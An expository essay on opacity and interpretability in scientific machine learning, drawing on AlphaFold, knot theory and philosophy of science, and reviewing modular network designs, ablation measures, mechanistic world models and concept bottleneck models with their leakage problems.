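# Interpretability and modular design in AI for science: what they can and cannot make intelligible

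## What is opaque in AI-driven science, and what there is to understand

Scientists in nearly every field now use machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program is fitted to data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. They use it to predict the shapes of proteins, forecast the weather, sort particle collisions and diagnose disease from images. Many of the most accurate programs are opaque, meaning that people cannot follow how the program gets from input to output, even when they can inspect every number in it. This may matter little to a company that recommends films, but scientists usually want to know why something happens as well as what will happen next, and an opaque program may give them only the prediction.

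Researchers are also increasingly using opaque methods in place of readable ones. Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026), in *From inference to prediction*, searched titles and abstracts from 1990 to 2025 for 255 machine-learning techniques and found 4.9 million publications that named at least one. They sorted the techniques by aim. Linear regression, for example, counts as inference because researchers use it to measure how particular variables matter, while neural networks count as prediction. In the health and social sciences, which have traditionally valued interpretability, predictive techniques are displacing inferential ones. Méndez Isla and colleagues date one wave of this shift to 2015–2021, when neural networks spread, and another to the years after 2022, when researchers began to rely on commercial models whose data and code they cannot see. Because the labels apply to techniques,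 a study that trained a neural network and then carefully analyzed how it works still counts as prediction.

### Neural networks, parameters and activations

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. Numbers that describe the input enter at the first layer: the brightness of each pixel in an image, say, or the entries in a medical record. Each unit in the next layer multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. If the incoming numbers are x₁, x₂ and so on, the unit's value is

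a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

where the w's are the weights, b is the constant and f is the function, which might turn every negative sum into zero and leave positive sums alone. The value a then serves as an input to the following layer, and so on until the last layer gives the output. The weights and constants are the network's parameters, and they stay fixed once training is over. The values of a are its activations, and they change with every input. "Deep learning" means the use of networks with many layers.

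The parameters are set by training rather than by hand, usually starting from random weights. The program computes an output, measures how far it is from the known right answer, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, makes those changes and repeats the cycle many times. The designer chooses the number of layers, the function f, the form of the data and the training method, and later tests the network on data held back from training. The philosopher Sullivan notes in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that a network with hundreds of layers could have hundreds of millions of adjustable weights.

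A foundation model is a large network of this sort, trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. Large language models are the most familiar example. In biology, a foundation model might learn by filling in hidden letters in millions of protein sequences. Laboratories can then reuse it to predict what a mutation does or which proteins bind to each other.

A neural network can be hard to understand even when all its parameters are available. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) grants that a network is fully transparent in a mathematical sense, since anyone with the file can look up every weight and compute every step. But the weights cannot be interpreted in terms of what the network models. In a regression that predicts crop yield from rainfall and temperature, the coefficient on rainfall describes how predicted yield changes with rainfall when temperature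 is held fixed. A single weight deep inside a network does not correspond to anything an agronomist has a word for, and its effect on the output depends on all the other weights. Someone could redo the arithmetic for one input and reproduce the output without being able to say which property of the input was decisive or what the network would do with a different one.

### AlphaFold

AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, has become the standard example. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists had tried for fifty years to compute a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. AlphaFold does this very accurately, and its makers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

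*Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, an opinion essay in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, compares AlphaFold with Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's equations for the nerve impulse. Those equations have four variables, and a student can remember the gist: sodium rushes into the cell quickly, potassium leaves slowly, and the interplay makes a spike. The student can then work out what a slower potassium current would do without using a computer, whereas nobody can run AlphaFold in their head. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (Krenn, Pollice and colleagues, 2022) compares AlphaFold to an oracle whose answers are right but whose reasoning is hidden, though it allows that AlphaFold may later help people towards understanding.

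AlphaFold is still partly intelligible. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) point out that AlphaFold's designers built in the biological fact that parts of a protein close together in the folded shape tend to have correlated histories of mutation. A biologist can therefore say in broad terms what evidence the system uses. This doesn't explain how the network gets from correlated mutations to the position of each atom, or how a real protein chain finds its shape in water.

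### The model, the phenomenon and the result

In the AlphaFold case, a scientist might want to understand three things: the model (the network and its parameters), the phenomenon the model is about (protein folding), and the result (such as the predicted shape of one enzyme). A biologist can look at that shape, see where a drug might bind and compare it with an X-ray measurement, and so understand the result reasonably well with little grasp of the network or of folding.

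In Sullivan's main example, the gap is instead between the model and the cities it is meant to explain. In the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, two types of coin sit on a checkerboard. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbours are of the other type, the coin moves to the nearest free square, and the process repeats until no coin moves. The board ends up segregated, even though a coin stays put when as few as 30% of its neighbours are of its own type. The model and its result are easy to understand, even if nobody can say beforehand where a particular coin will end up. But explaining why Chicago is segregated also requires evidence that such mild preferences actually lead people to move, and there was none when Schelling published. Limited support came years later. If the evidence had instead shown that institutional racism accounts for all real segregation, the model would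 be just as clear but would not explain segregation in any actual city.

In the opposite case, from mathematics, an opaque model led to a result that people could prove. Duede bases his argument on this case (below).

### Interpretability and explainability

Authors disagree about what the common terms "interpretability" and "explainability" mean. Interpretability is the degree to which people can follow how a model turns its inputs into its outputs. Explainability is the degree to which users can account for a model's output in terms they already understand, such as known quantities and causes.

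Gambhir and colleagues, who are physicists, make much the same distinction, tying interpretability to a model's structure and explainability to its scientific content. Newton's law of gravitation is equally interpretable whatever value the gravitational constant takes, because a reader can see from the form of the law how the force changes with mass and distance. Whether the constant has a physical meaning is a matter of explainability. A model can be interpretable without being explainable. For example, cosmologists use simple formulas, with parameters tuned to simulations, to describe how dark matter thins out from the centre of a halo. They know how each parameter changes the curve, so the formulas are interpretable, but they cannot say why halos have that profile.

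Gambhir and colleagues argue that a model cannot be explainable without being at least slightly interpretable, since a scientist has to pick out some component or behaviour of the model before connecting it to known physics. For example, physicists often train a network as a fast approximation of a slow simulation. Although the network's internals remain opaque, they can probe its behaviour in different regimes and use the original physics to explain where it should hold and where it should fail. By that standard AlphaFold should be partly explainable, but Gambhir and colleagues list it among the models that are neither interpretable nor explainable. This classification also fits poorly with their own remark about mutation histories, though they do say that the categories are a matter of degree and depend partly on the observer.

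Others define the terms differently. For Mengaldo (2024), in *Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science*, interpretability lets a scientist see *what* data a model relied on, and explanation is the human work of saying *why* those data matter. Zachary Lipton, a computer scientist whom Méndez Isla and colleagues follow, counts as interpretability both transparency about a model's internal workings and justifications produced afterwards, which may not reveal those workings. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, observes that some writers apply "transparency" and "opacity" to the computational elements of an AI system and others to the models to which those elements belong. A claim that some method "makes the model interpretable" therefore conveys little unless the reader knows what its author would count as success.

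### How much opacity matters

Philosophers of science took up the problem of opacity before deep learning, in connection with large computer simulations. Most of them start from Paul Humphreys's definition. In his 2009 version, quoted in Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all the elements of the process that bear on what it entitles them to believe. On this definition, opacity is relative to a person and a time, and a process could become less opaque as people learn more. In 2004, Humphreys wrote that where opacity cannot be removed, scientists must stop insisting on transparency and improve their models by trial and error.

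Creel thinks it is too early to give up, and that this view misidentifies the difficulty. Humphreys emphasized the speed of computation and suggested that a process would become transparent if it were slowed down enough for a person to examine each step. But a modern computer does even the simplest sum too fast to watch, and anyone can still understand it afterwards from the code and logs. A long program might take more than a lifetime to check by hand, and even a person who had checked every step could fail to see how the steps work together or how much each one contributed.

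She replaces the single notion with three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm a program carries out, meaning the high-level rules that take it from input to output. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened in a particular run, with particular hardware and data. Each helps find a different kind of error. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey implemented the same model with two standard software packages and, by comparing the results, found coding mistakes that their field had not known about. In balloon-borne telescopes, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics and corrupt the data, which reading the code would not reveal. None of the three kinds guarantees another. With a small neural network, an observer can trace every unit's response to an image and so predict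 the classification without knowing what rule the network has learned.

Creel wants transparency partly because of such errors and partly for the sake of explanation. On some leading accounts, explaining a phenomenon means describing its mechanism, the parts whose interactions produce it, and a list of inputs and outputs doesn't describe those parts. This argument is persuasive but limited. The units of AlphaFold are not parts of a protein, and a complete account of how a network computes would explain nature only if someone had also shown that the computation corresponds to something in nature.

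Sullivan argues that the obstacle to understanding a phenomenon through a model is "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. Her example is Deep Patient, a network that researchers at Mount Sinai in New York trained on the medical records of over 700,000 people. They tested its predictions of 78 diseases on 76,214 patients and reported a 15% gain in predictive accuracy. One of its makers, Joel Dudley, said that they could build such models but did not know how they work. Deep Patient shows that past records are enough to predict schizophrenia, for instance, better than before, which Sullivan calls a how-possibly explanation. But a doctor cannot learn from it why a certain marker goes with the disease. Sullivan attributes this to missing evidence that the network has picked up real causes rather than stand-ins for them, not to the network's opacity.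 Seeing all the weights would not supply that evidence.

She concedes that people can learn very little from a model if they know only its inputs and outputs, and that they need at least a rough idea of which features it uses. Her example is a classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, a flaw that a map of the influential pixels can reveal. Scientists often find out that the link is bad through some degree of interpretability, so the two obstacles are less separate than her thesis suggests. Much also depends on how strict a standard we set for understanding. A scientist could have excellent evidence that a network tracks the real causes of a disease without being able to name any of them, and many people would hesitate to say that this scientist understands the disease.

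Sullivan (2022), in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, later adds that the more serious the consequences of being wrong, the more a model needs both strong outside validation and transparency about its inner workings. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, re-examines the analogy with toy models, such as Schelling's, on which the original argument relies.

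Duede asks what scientists do with a model's output. He uses Hans Reichenbach's distinction between the context of discovery, in which people arrive at an idea, and the context of justification, in which they establish that it is true. A chemist may get an idea from a dream without having to explain the dream, provided the experiment works. Duede argues that scientists can likewise get ideas from an opaque model without explaining the model, if experiments confirm those ideas.

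His best case comes from knot theory. Mathematicians describe a knot by invariants, numbers that stay the same however one bends the loop. Some invariants come from geometry and others from algebra, and nobody had shown that the two sorts were connected. In 2021 Alex Davies, Petar Veličković and colleagues trained a network to predict an algebraic invariant, the signature σ, from a knot's geometric invariants. Guessing would have been right about 25% of the time; the network was right about 78% of the time, so a connection very probably existed. They then measured how sensitive the network's error was to each geometric input, and three quantities stood out: the real and imaginary parts of the meridional translation μ, and the longitudinal translation λ. From these the mathematicians defined a new quantity, the natural slope, which is the real part of λ/μ, and conjectured how it relates to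 the signature. They constructed awkward knots that broke the conjecture, revised it, and proved that there is a constant c such that every hyperbolic knot K satisfies

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) · inj(K)⁻³

where vol and inj are two further geometric quantities, the volume and the injectivity radius. The proof makes no use of the network. Had the network been badly trained, the theorem would be just as true.

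Duede anticipates the objection that the sensitivity measurement was itself interpretation. He answers that it concerned only the inputs, which everyone already understood, and that the researchers could have found the same quantities by trying combinations of inputs one by one. His answer is fair as far as the proof is concerned. It also means that, in this much-cited success for an opaque model, the researchers reached the right conjecture faster by using a modest explanation of the model.

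The argument also applies only to cases in which people go on to establish the claim by independent means. Duede gives protein folding as an example of scientists instead treating the network's output as the finding. A laboratory can test any one predicted structure, but biologists who use untested predictions rely on the system's track record. Duede thinks a track record alone usually does not meet a discipline's standards of justification.

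### Three roles for AI

Krenn and colleagues ask what would count as a gain in scientists' understanding. They use a test from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks. People can understand a phenomenon if there is an intelligible theory of it, and a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation. A program that found the best battery material would fail this test if chemists could not use the underlying principle elsewhere.

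Krenn and colleagues distinguish three roles for AI, drawing on the literature and on accounts that dozens of scientists sent them. In the first two, a person does the understanding. AI can be an instrument, a "computational microscope" that provides data experiments cannot yet obtain, as when simulations of the SARS-CoV-2 spike protein revealed new functions for the sugars attached to it. It can also be a source of inspiration. A computer search through the structures of ammonia at high pressure found alternating layers of NH₂ and NH₄ where the researchers expected a dense NH₃ phase. They recognised this as spontaneous ionisation, and chemists now use the idea without any simulation. The knot-theory network is another example of this second role.

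The remaining role is an agent of understanding, a system that would itself grasp a new idea and apply it to new problems. They had found no example by 2022, but they proposed a test for one: a teacher, human or machine, explains a theory to a student, and a referee questions both separately. If the referee cannot tell the student's explanations from the teacher's by their quality, the teacher has understood. The test makes understanding depend on teaching, and they state without argument their belief that a machine's insight could always be passed on, however far it went beyond what experts know.

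### Two responses

Researchers who want more than prediction can take two approaches. They can build a model to be interpretable from the start, as a short equation, a few named quantities, or separate modules that each do an identifiable job. Or they can train an opaque model first and then explain it, for instance by scoring how much each input contributed to an output or by cataloguing the patterns in its activations. Gambhir and colleagues call these approaches intrinsic and post-hoc, and Mengaldo calls them ante-hoc and post-hoc.

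Mengaldo expects a readable model to show more faithfully what it relies on, but notes that it may do worse on complex tasks, though this is still disputed. A post-hoc method leaves the accurate model unchanged, but its explanation may be unreliable or only one of several that fit equally well. In *Explainable AI*, Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) have high hopes that such explanations will lead to new science, but warn that they can create a false sense of understanding, especially when they resemble human reasoning. They want researchers to test whether explanations are stable and match real causal influence. A researcher can also combine the two approaches by training an opaque network on the data and then searching for a short equation that reproduces what the network computes.

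## Dividing a network into modules

Dividing a network into modules, parts that have few connections to the rest, can make it easier to understand. Nobody can study a million weights at once, but if the network consists of ten parts that hardly affect one another, a person can study each part separately and then the few connections between them.

*From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) traces this idea to Herbert Simon and David Marr. Simon observed that complex systems are often nearly decomposable, meaning that they consist of subsystems whose parts interact much more strongly with each other than with anything outside. They also tend to repeat a few kinds of part many times, so a short description can cover a large structure. Marr's principle of modular design was that a large computation should consist of parts as nearly independent as the task allows. People can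 then correct or improve one part without upsetting the others, much as a mechanic can replace a car's brakes without knowing how the radio works.

Modular design helps a mechanic because a car's brakes and radio do different jobs. Cutting most of the connections between two parts of a neural network does not ensure that they do different jobs.

### Wiring and function

A network is structurally modular if it has many connections within each part and few between parts. A module is functionally specialised if it does one identifiable job that the others don't do. A network can be structurally modular without having specialised modules, just as two offices connected by a single telephone line could each handle half of every case.

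The modularity of a network's wiring is fairly easy to measure. The usual score, Q, is the share of connections that fall within modules minus the share expected if the network were rewired at random, with each unit keeping its number of connections. Q is zero when the modules are no more separate than expected by chance, and it cannot exceed ½ for two modules of equal size. A simpler score, called isolation, divides the total weight of a module's internal connections by the total weight of all its connections.

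To measure function, researchers often use ablation: they disable one part and see what the network can no longer do. Neuroscientists look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs one ability and spares another, while damage to a second region does the reverse. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, turn this into an index for two parts and two tasks:

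DDI = max(0, min(s₁, s₂) − max(c₁, c₂))

Here s₁ and s₂ are the drops in accuracy on the task each ablation was meant to impair, and c₁ and c₂ are the drops on the task it was meant to spare. Suppose disabling part A lowers accuracy by 40 percentage points on task 1 and 5 on task 2, while disabling part B lowers it by 35 points on task 2 and 10 on task 1. The index is then 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25. It reaches 1 only if each ablation completely destroys one ability and leaves the other intact.

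### Fixed subnetworks

The most direct way to get modules is to build separate subnetworks and limit the connections between them, as biologists do when they wire a network to follow known pathways in the cell. Sarthak Mittal, Yoshua Bengio and Guillaume Lajoie put the obvious question in the title of a 2022 paper, *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*

Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, had already tried to answer it for about the simplest network that has modules at all. They joined two subnetworks of 100 neurons each and showed each one a different handwritten digit. The network had to name one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit if they differed. The subnetworks therefore had to communicate, but each needed to pass on only whether its own digit was odd or even, so each could specialise in reading its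 own. Béna and Goodman varied p, the fraction of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction that actually existed, from a single connection to all of them. For this network

Q = ½ · (1 − p) / (1 + p)

They measured specialisation in three ways. First, they passed each subnetwork's output through a bottleneck of five neurons, froze everything before it and retrained the last step to name a digit. A specialised subnetwork should do well on its own digit and badly on its neighbour's. Without the bottleneck, the last step could learn to name digits even from a subnetwork with random, untrained weights. Second, they searched for the 5% of weights that best recognised one digit and counted how many lay in each subnetwork. Third, they checked how similar a subnetwork's activations remained when only its neighbour's digit changed.

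All three measures rose as the wiring became more separate, but the bottleneck and activation tests showed hardly any specialisation until p fell below 0.01 (fewer than 100 connections each way). The weight search measure rose more gradually, and not substantially until p had fallen to about 0.11. A network with a Q of 0.35 (about 18% of the possible connections) could have almost no specialisation. Larger networks may behave differently from this toy one, but the result shows that moderately separate wiring is not enough to infer separate jobs.

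The final version of the study, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025), adds that specialisation appeared only when the features of the environment were meaningfully separable, and mostly when the network's resources were tight. Specialisation also changed over time, depending on when information passed between the modules and how much could pass. A label such as "the module for the left digit" might therefore be correct only at some moments.

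Researchers can also encourage separate functions directly. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* (2025) describes a training method that penalises two groups of neurons for carrying the same information. On a memory task with two independent channels, the groups specialised when trained with the penalty, whereas without it the neurons responded to mixtures of both channels. The groups separated in function before they separated in wiring.

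### Mixture of experts

In a mixture of experts, the network chooses which modules to use for each input. The modules, known as experts, are subnetworks, and a small extra component, the router, scores them. Let h be the list of activations that reaches the router, and let w_k be the router's list of weights for expert k. A simple router computes

q_k = exp(w_k · h / τ) / Σ_j exp(w_j · h / τ)

where w_k · h is a weighted sum of the activations, like the one inside an ordinary unit. The division makes the scores add up to 1, and the "temperature" τ controls how strongly they favour the leading expert. The network then runs only the expert with the highest score, or the top few, and training adjusts the router along with the experts. Designers usually add a penalty for uneven use. Otherwise an expert that happens to do slightly better at the start gets more examples, improves faster and ends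 up with nearly all the inputs.

Large models use this design because it lets them hold many more parameters without using all of them for every input. Posner and colleagues note that experts often come to handle different kinds of input. But training favours whichever division reduces the prediction error, and that division might mean nothing to a biologist.

### Penalties on long connections

In 2023 Ziming Liu, Eric Gan and Max Tegmark proposed brain-inspired modular training, which gives every neuron a position and penalises long connections. Brains may have evolved their clustered wiring partly because space and energy are limited. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, applied the idea to small networks that learn to move through a grid. Their training adds this penalty to the usual objective:

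L = λ Σ log((d_ij − d_s)|w_ij| + 1)

The sum runs over all connections, w_ij is the weight between neurons i and j, d_ij is the distance between them, d_s adjusts how much length counts relative to weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training therefore shrinks long connections unless they improve the network's play enough to outweigh the penalty. From time to time, the program also swaps the positions of the most strongly connected neurons in each layer with those of other neurons if that lowers the penalty.

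As λ increased, the networks separated into modules that each handled movement along one axis. Soligo and colleagues tested this by disabling individual modules, setting all their parameters to −50. In a three-dimensional game with moving obstacles, disabling one module reduced forward and backward moves by 83%. In a game where the player must reach the correct one of two keys, disabling one module reduced up and down moves by 95%. The separation was less clean with a weaker penalty, where disabling one module reduced up and down moves by 91% but disabling the other reduced left and right moves by only 42%. Some information stayed shared at every penalty strength, since both modules in the key game needed information about which key was the target.

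When modules first emerged, the average score was 11.4% and 12.5% lower in the two obstacle games and 0.8% lower in the key game, though the networks also had at least about 90% fewer parameters. The axes were a favourable case because the network received each object's position as coordinates and acted by moving along the same coordinates. The modules therefore recovered a division already in the data, whereas a microscope image isn't divided in this way beforehand.

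In the video game Pong, the same penalty produced only one module, but it still helped by leaving the network with few connections. The network kept a strong connection to the opponent's position. The opponent in training always followed the ball, so the network had learned to rely on this and was not robust to an opponent that played differently. Soligo and colleagues removed that input and retrained the network, with only a small loss in performance.

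### Competition between groups of neurons

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, do without a router. They divide a layer into groups of neurons and let the groups compete for each image. A group's response, E_k, is the square root of the sum of its squared activations. The program converts the responses into shares q_k with the same formula as a router's, using E_k in place of w_k · h, and sets every group except the strongest to zero. Training minimises

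L = L_task + α [average of H(q(x)) − H(q̄)]

where L_task is the ordinary classification error, q(x) is the list of shares for one image, q̄ is the average list over many images, and α sets how much the competition matters. H is entropy, which is zero when one group has the whole share and largest when all groups have equal shares. The first term in the bracket therefore pushes each image towards a single group, and the second makes sure that the images as a whole use all the groups. Neither term uses the images' labels.

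They trained a small network on photographs from 100 categories, with the 512 neurons of one layer divided into four competing groups. It was right 57.84% of the time, against 58.77% for an ordinary network. To measure specialisation, they calculated the mutual information between the winning group and the category, which is how much knowing the group reduces uncertainty about the category. The maximum possible was about 1.39. It was 0.036 in the ordinary network and 0.649 with competition. A rival method, which changes the wiring by concentrating the weights inside the groups, reached only 0.049. Categories of the same broad kind, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a group about three times as often as expected by chance. Accuracy also held up better with competition than with a learned router as the number of groups grew. With 16 groups, it was 56.81% with competition and 51% with the router.

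The ablation results are less impressive. For each category, Rossigneux and Haroun identified the group that won most often. They then disabled each group in turn and compared the accuracy lost on that group's own categories with the accuracy lost on the others. In the layer just described, the losses were 22.38 and 11.39 points, a gap of 10.99, but an ordinary network divided the same way had a gap of 10.58. The next layer showed a clearer effect, 18.15 points against 6.77. The wiring-based method had the largest gap in the first of these layers, at 21.90, but one of its groups accounted for 69 of the 100 categories.

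These ablations come from one training run per method, so small differences mean little. But the winning group became about eighteen times as informative about the category, while disabling it caused barely more selective damage than it did in an ordinary network. Béna and Goodman's three measures broadly agreed, but mutual information and ablation can clearly disagree. Without the baseline, the gap of 10.99 would probably have looked like good evidence of specialisation.

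### Modules that single neurons do not show

Training may produce some specialisation by itself, so an ordinary network can have gaps like these. The specialisation may also be hard to see. For example, a network might compute two independent quantities, u and v, in two neurons, one with the activation u + v and the other with u − v. Disabling either neuron damages both quantities, so they look inseparable. But half the sum of the activations is u and half the difference is v, so someone who knows these combinations can remove one quantity and leave the other intact.

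Saha and colleagues looked for such combinations in larger networks. They multiplied the list of activations h by a matrix Q (unrelated to the modularity score) and divided the result into a part for task A, a part for task B and a remainder. They tried three kinds of matrix, each more flexible than the last: one that only reorders the neurons, one that rotates the activations, and one that can also stretch and skew them. To ablate a part, they set it to zero, transformed the activations back and ran the rest of the network.

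They trained networks of 256 units on 11 tasks from neuroscience and compared two tasks that share no obvious computation. One was to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other was to report the stronger of two stimuli. When the units used tanh, a smooth function that levels off at both ends, the double-dissociation index was 0.00 for single neurons chosen by how much they varied in each task. The best reordering gave 0.08, a rotation 0.37 and a general linear transformation 0.47. In networks that used softplus instead, the index was already 0.59 for single neurons. Whether the modules show up at the level of neurons can thus depend on a technical detail, the function the units use.

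A further experiment used networks that judged either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on a cue. A general transformation separated the two judgements, whereas reordering and rotation did not. After this transformation, ablating a 15-dimensional motion part reduced accuracy by about 39% on motion and less than 4% on colour. Saha and colleagues also found the single direction in the activations that best predicted the motion signal. It predicted the signal well, but removing it changed accuracy by less than 0.5%, so a network can contain information in a form that it hardly depends on.

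The separation seems to be a real property of the trained networks, although a flexible enough transformation might create one that was not there before. The learned matrices gave an average index of 0.261, while random matrices that stretched the activations just as much gave 0.0009. Matrices trained on shuffled answers gave 0.010. For pairs of tasks that share much of their computation, the index stayed at or below 0.052 even with the most favourable settings.

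Saha and colleagues also separated subject from artistic style in image models and grammar from meaning in language models. They tested these separations by looking up the most similar items within each part, rather than by ablation. In one image model, the closest matches in the style part shared the original picture's style 16 times as often as those in the subject part. This shows that the two kinds of information are separable, but not whether the model can do one job without the other.

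For a scientist who hopes to discover something, the greater difficulty is that the method requires users to specify the functions in advance. Saha and colleagues chose the two functions and trained the matrix on examples of each. A biologist who does not know which processes a network has separated could not use the method to find them.

### When modules do not match causes

A network could have perfectly specialised modules that correspond to nothing in nature. Suppose one module sees only a, another sees only b, and the network adds their outputs to predict a plant's growth:

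y = g(a) + h(b)

Adding 5 to every output of g and subtracting 5 from every output of h changes no prediction, so no amount of data on growth can show which version of g and h is correct.

This does little harm as long as a and b vary independently. If two versions of the network, g₁ + h₁ and g₂ + h₂, agree for every combination of a and b, then

g₁(a) − g₂(a) = h₂(b) − h₁(b)

The left side does not depend on b and the right side does not depend on a, so both equal a constant. The data therefore determine how growth changes with each input, and the only choice left is how to divide a fixed amount between the modules.

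If a and b always move together, the data do much less to determine g and h. Suppose the true rule is y = 2a + 3b, and b equals a in all the data. Then 2a + 3b, 5a and 5b all fit perfectly. More generally, adding any function of a to g and subtracting the same function of b from h leaves the fit unchanged. If a network has learned 5a, disabling its module for b doesn't change its output, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that b has no effect on the plant's growth. To find b's actual effect, someone has to change b while holding a fixed, or find data in which the two vary separately. Methods that split an equation into independent parts have the same problem.

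Ablation therefore provides evidence about the model. It can be excellent evidence that a network has a certain module without reducing what Sullivan calls link uncertainty.

### Mechanistic world models

Posner and colleagues accept that modularity alone is not enough and argue that what the modules represent is crucial. An expert in a mixture of experts represents whatever helps prediction, whereas they want each module to represent a mechanism that produces the observations. In July 2026 they proposed a "mechanistic world model". A world model learns to predict how its environment will change, and theirs would make its predictions with a library of mechanisms that it reuses across situations.

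The design has three main ingredients. The first is a set of typed variables, quantities that the system infers from its observations and sorts by their role, as a physicist sorts quantities into masses, distances and forces. The system would learn the types itself. The second is the library of mechanisms. Each mechanism is a pair

m = (Σ_m, f_m)

where Σ_m lists the types of variable that go in and come out, and f_m is the rule that connects them. Because Σ_m mentions only types, the rule is not tied to any particular object. The third ingredient is a set of bindings, which assign actual variables to the places in a mechanism. A mechanism for gravity, for example, might take two masses and a distance and return a force. One binding would apply it to the Earth and the Moon and another to the Sun and Mars, and the rule would be the same in both. A binding that put a distance where a mass belongs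 would be invalid.

To train such a system, they would minimise a sum of three terms:

Ω_p + Ω_c + Σ_e L_pred(e)

Ω_p penalises complicated variables and mechanisms, Ω_c favours reusing the same mechanisms across environments, and L_pred(e) is the prediction error in environment e.

Reuse is the most promising part of the proposal, as the plant example shows. If the system had to use the same two modules in a second greenhouse where a and b varied separately, 5a would predict badly there, while 2a + 3b would still predict well. But with data from the first greenhouse alone, a preference for simplicity would favor 5a, which needs one module, over the true rule, which needs two. The constant would also remain undetermined unless one module appeared somewhere without the other. Posner and colleagues acknowledge that no existing theory fully settles when a system could recover the right variables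 and mechanisms.

No working system yet puts the whole design into practice. The paper compares ten existing systems on six criteria, including discovering variables, learning mechanisms and scaling up, and none meets more than four. Its own proposal is marked as meeting all six, but those marks describe what a future system should do and are not test results. According to the paper, COMET comes closest. It learns a library of modules through competition and chooses which one applies to each object in a scene. When the environment changes, it can combine its modules differently and update only the relevant ones. But it does not discover its own variables, handles only interactions between pairs of objects and does not yet scale. Other systems, such as DreamCoder and PoE-World, store their mechanisms as short, readable programs, but have so far worked only on symbolic problems and simple games.

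Posner and colleagues accept that larger predictive models might develop some of these properties without being designed to. To decide between the two routes, researchers would need test problems whose true variables and mechanisms are already known, so that they could check a system's modules as well as its predictions. Posner and colleagues say that current benchmarks do not provide this.

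## Models built from named scientific concepts

The system that Posner and colleagues propose would have to discover its own variables. Researchers can avoid that problem by deciding before training what the parts of a network should mean. Some make the network predict concepts that experts already use and base its answer on those predictions. Others copy a diagram of known biology, so that each unit stands for a gene or cellular process and connects only to related units.

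### Concept bottleneck models

A radiologist grading arthritis in a knee looks for bone spurs, a narrow joint space and other signs, and then combines them into a grade. A concept bottleneck model divides the work in the same way. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write it as two functions:

ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

The function g is a large neural network that turns the image x into a list of scores ĉ, one for each concept. The function f is usually much smaller and turns those scores into the prediction ŷ. The list is a bottleneck because nothing else from the image reaches f.

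Training requires examples in which people have labelled both the right answer y and the concepts c. In joint training, the program minimises

Σ_i [ L_Y(f(g(x_i)), y_i) + λ Σ_j L_j(g_j(x_i), c_ij) ]

where i runs over the examples and j over the concepts. L_Y measures the error in the final answer, L_j measures the error on concept j, and λ sets how much the concepts count. If λ is zero, the result is an ordinary network whose middle units need not mean anything. Developers can also train g first and then train f on its scores (sequential training), or train f on the true concept labels without using g at all (independent training).

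Koh and colleagues tried this on 36,369 knee X-rays, with ten clinical signs as concepts. On a scale from 0 to 3, the joint model's typical error was 0.418, slightly lower than an ordinary network's 0.441. They also tried it on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour as concepts. The joint model misidentified 19.9% of the birds, slightly more than the ordinary network's 17.5%, and independent training raised the error to 24.0%.

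A user can edit a concept's score. Suppose the model gives "bone spur" a high score, but the radiologist sees that the white patch is an artefact. She sets the score to zero, and f recalculates the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections with the recorded labels, and correcting two of the ten signs reduced the error in the knee grades from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. In a version they trained with λ = 0.01 instead of 1, replacing the scores with the true values made the grades slightly less accurate, because the units no longer matched their names well.

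Editing a concept score shows how the model responds, which may differ from how a knee would respond. Koh and colleagues imagine that swelling accompanies arthritis but does not cause it. A model could then use swelling to predict arthritis, and correcting its swelling score would improve the prediction, even though making a knee swell would not cause arthritis.

### Leakage

A concept unit leaks when its score carries information beyond the concept it is named for. This can happen because the score is usually a number, such as 0.83, rather than a yes or no.

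Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a network with two concept units, "is 4" and "is 5", on handwritten digits that included no fours or fives. Both concepts were absent from every image, so their true values could not help tell odd digits from even ones. Yet a second network, trained to do this from the two units' scores alone, was right 69% of the time instead of the expected 50%. Each score depends on how far an image is from the boundary between a four (or a five) and everything else. That distance differs from digit to digit, and the second network had learned to use the differences.

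Mahinpei and colleagues used sequential training here, so g could not have learned to pass on information about odd and even digits. Joint training rewards g for doing so. In another test, the answer depended on whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the model had units for only two of the numbers. A network given the true signs of those two scored 0.875 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The bottleneck model scored 0.999 because its two named units also carried information about the third number. Someone judging the named concepts by the weights in f would therefore have overestimated their importance.

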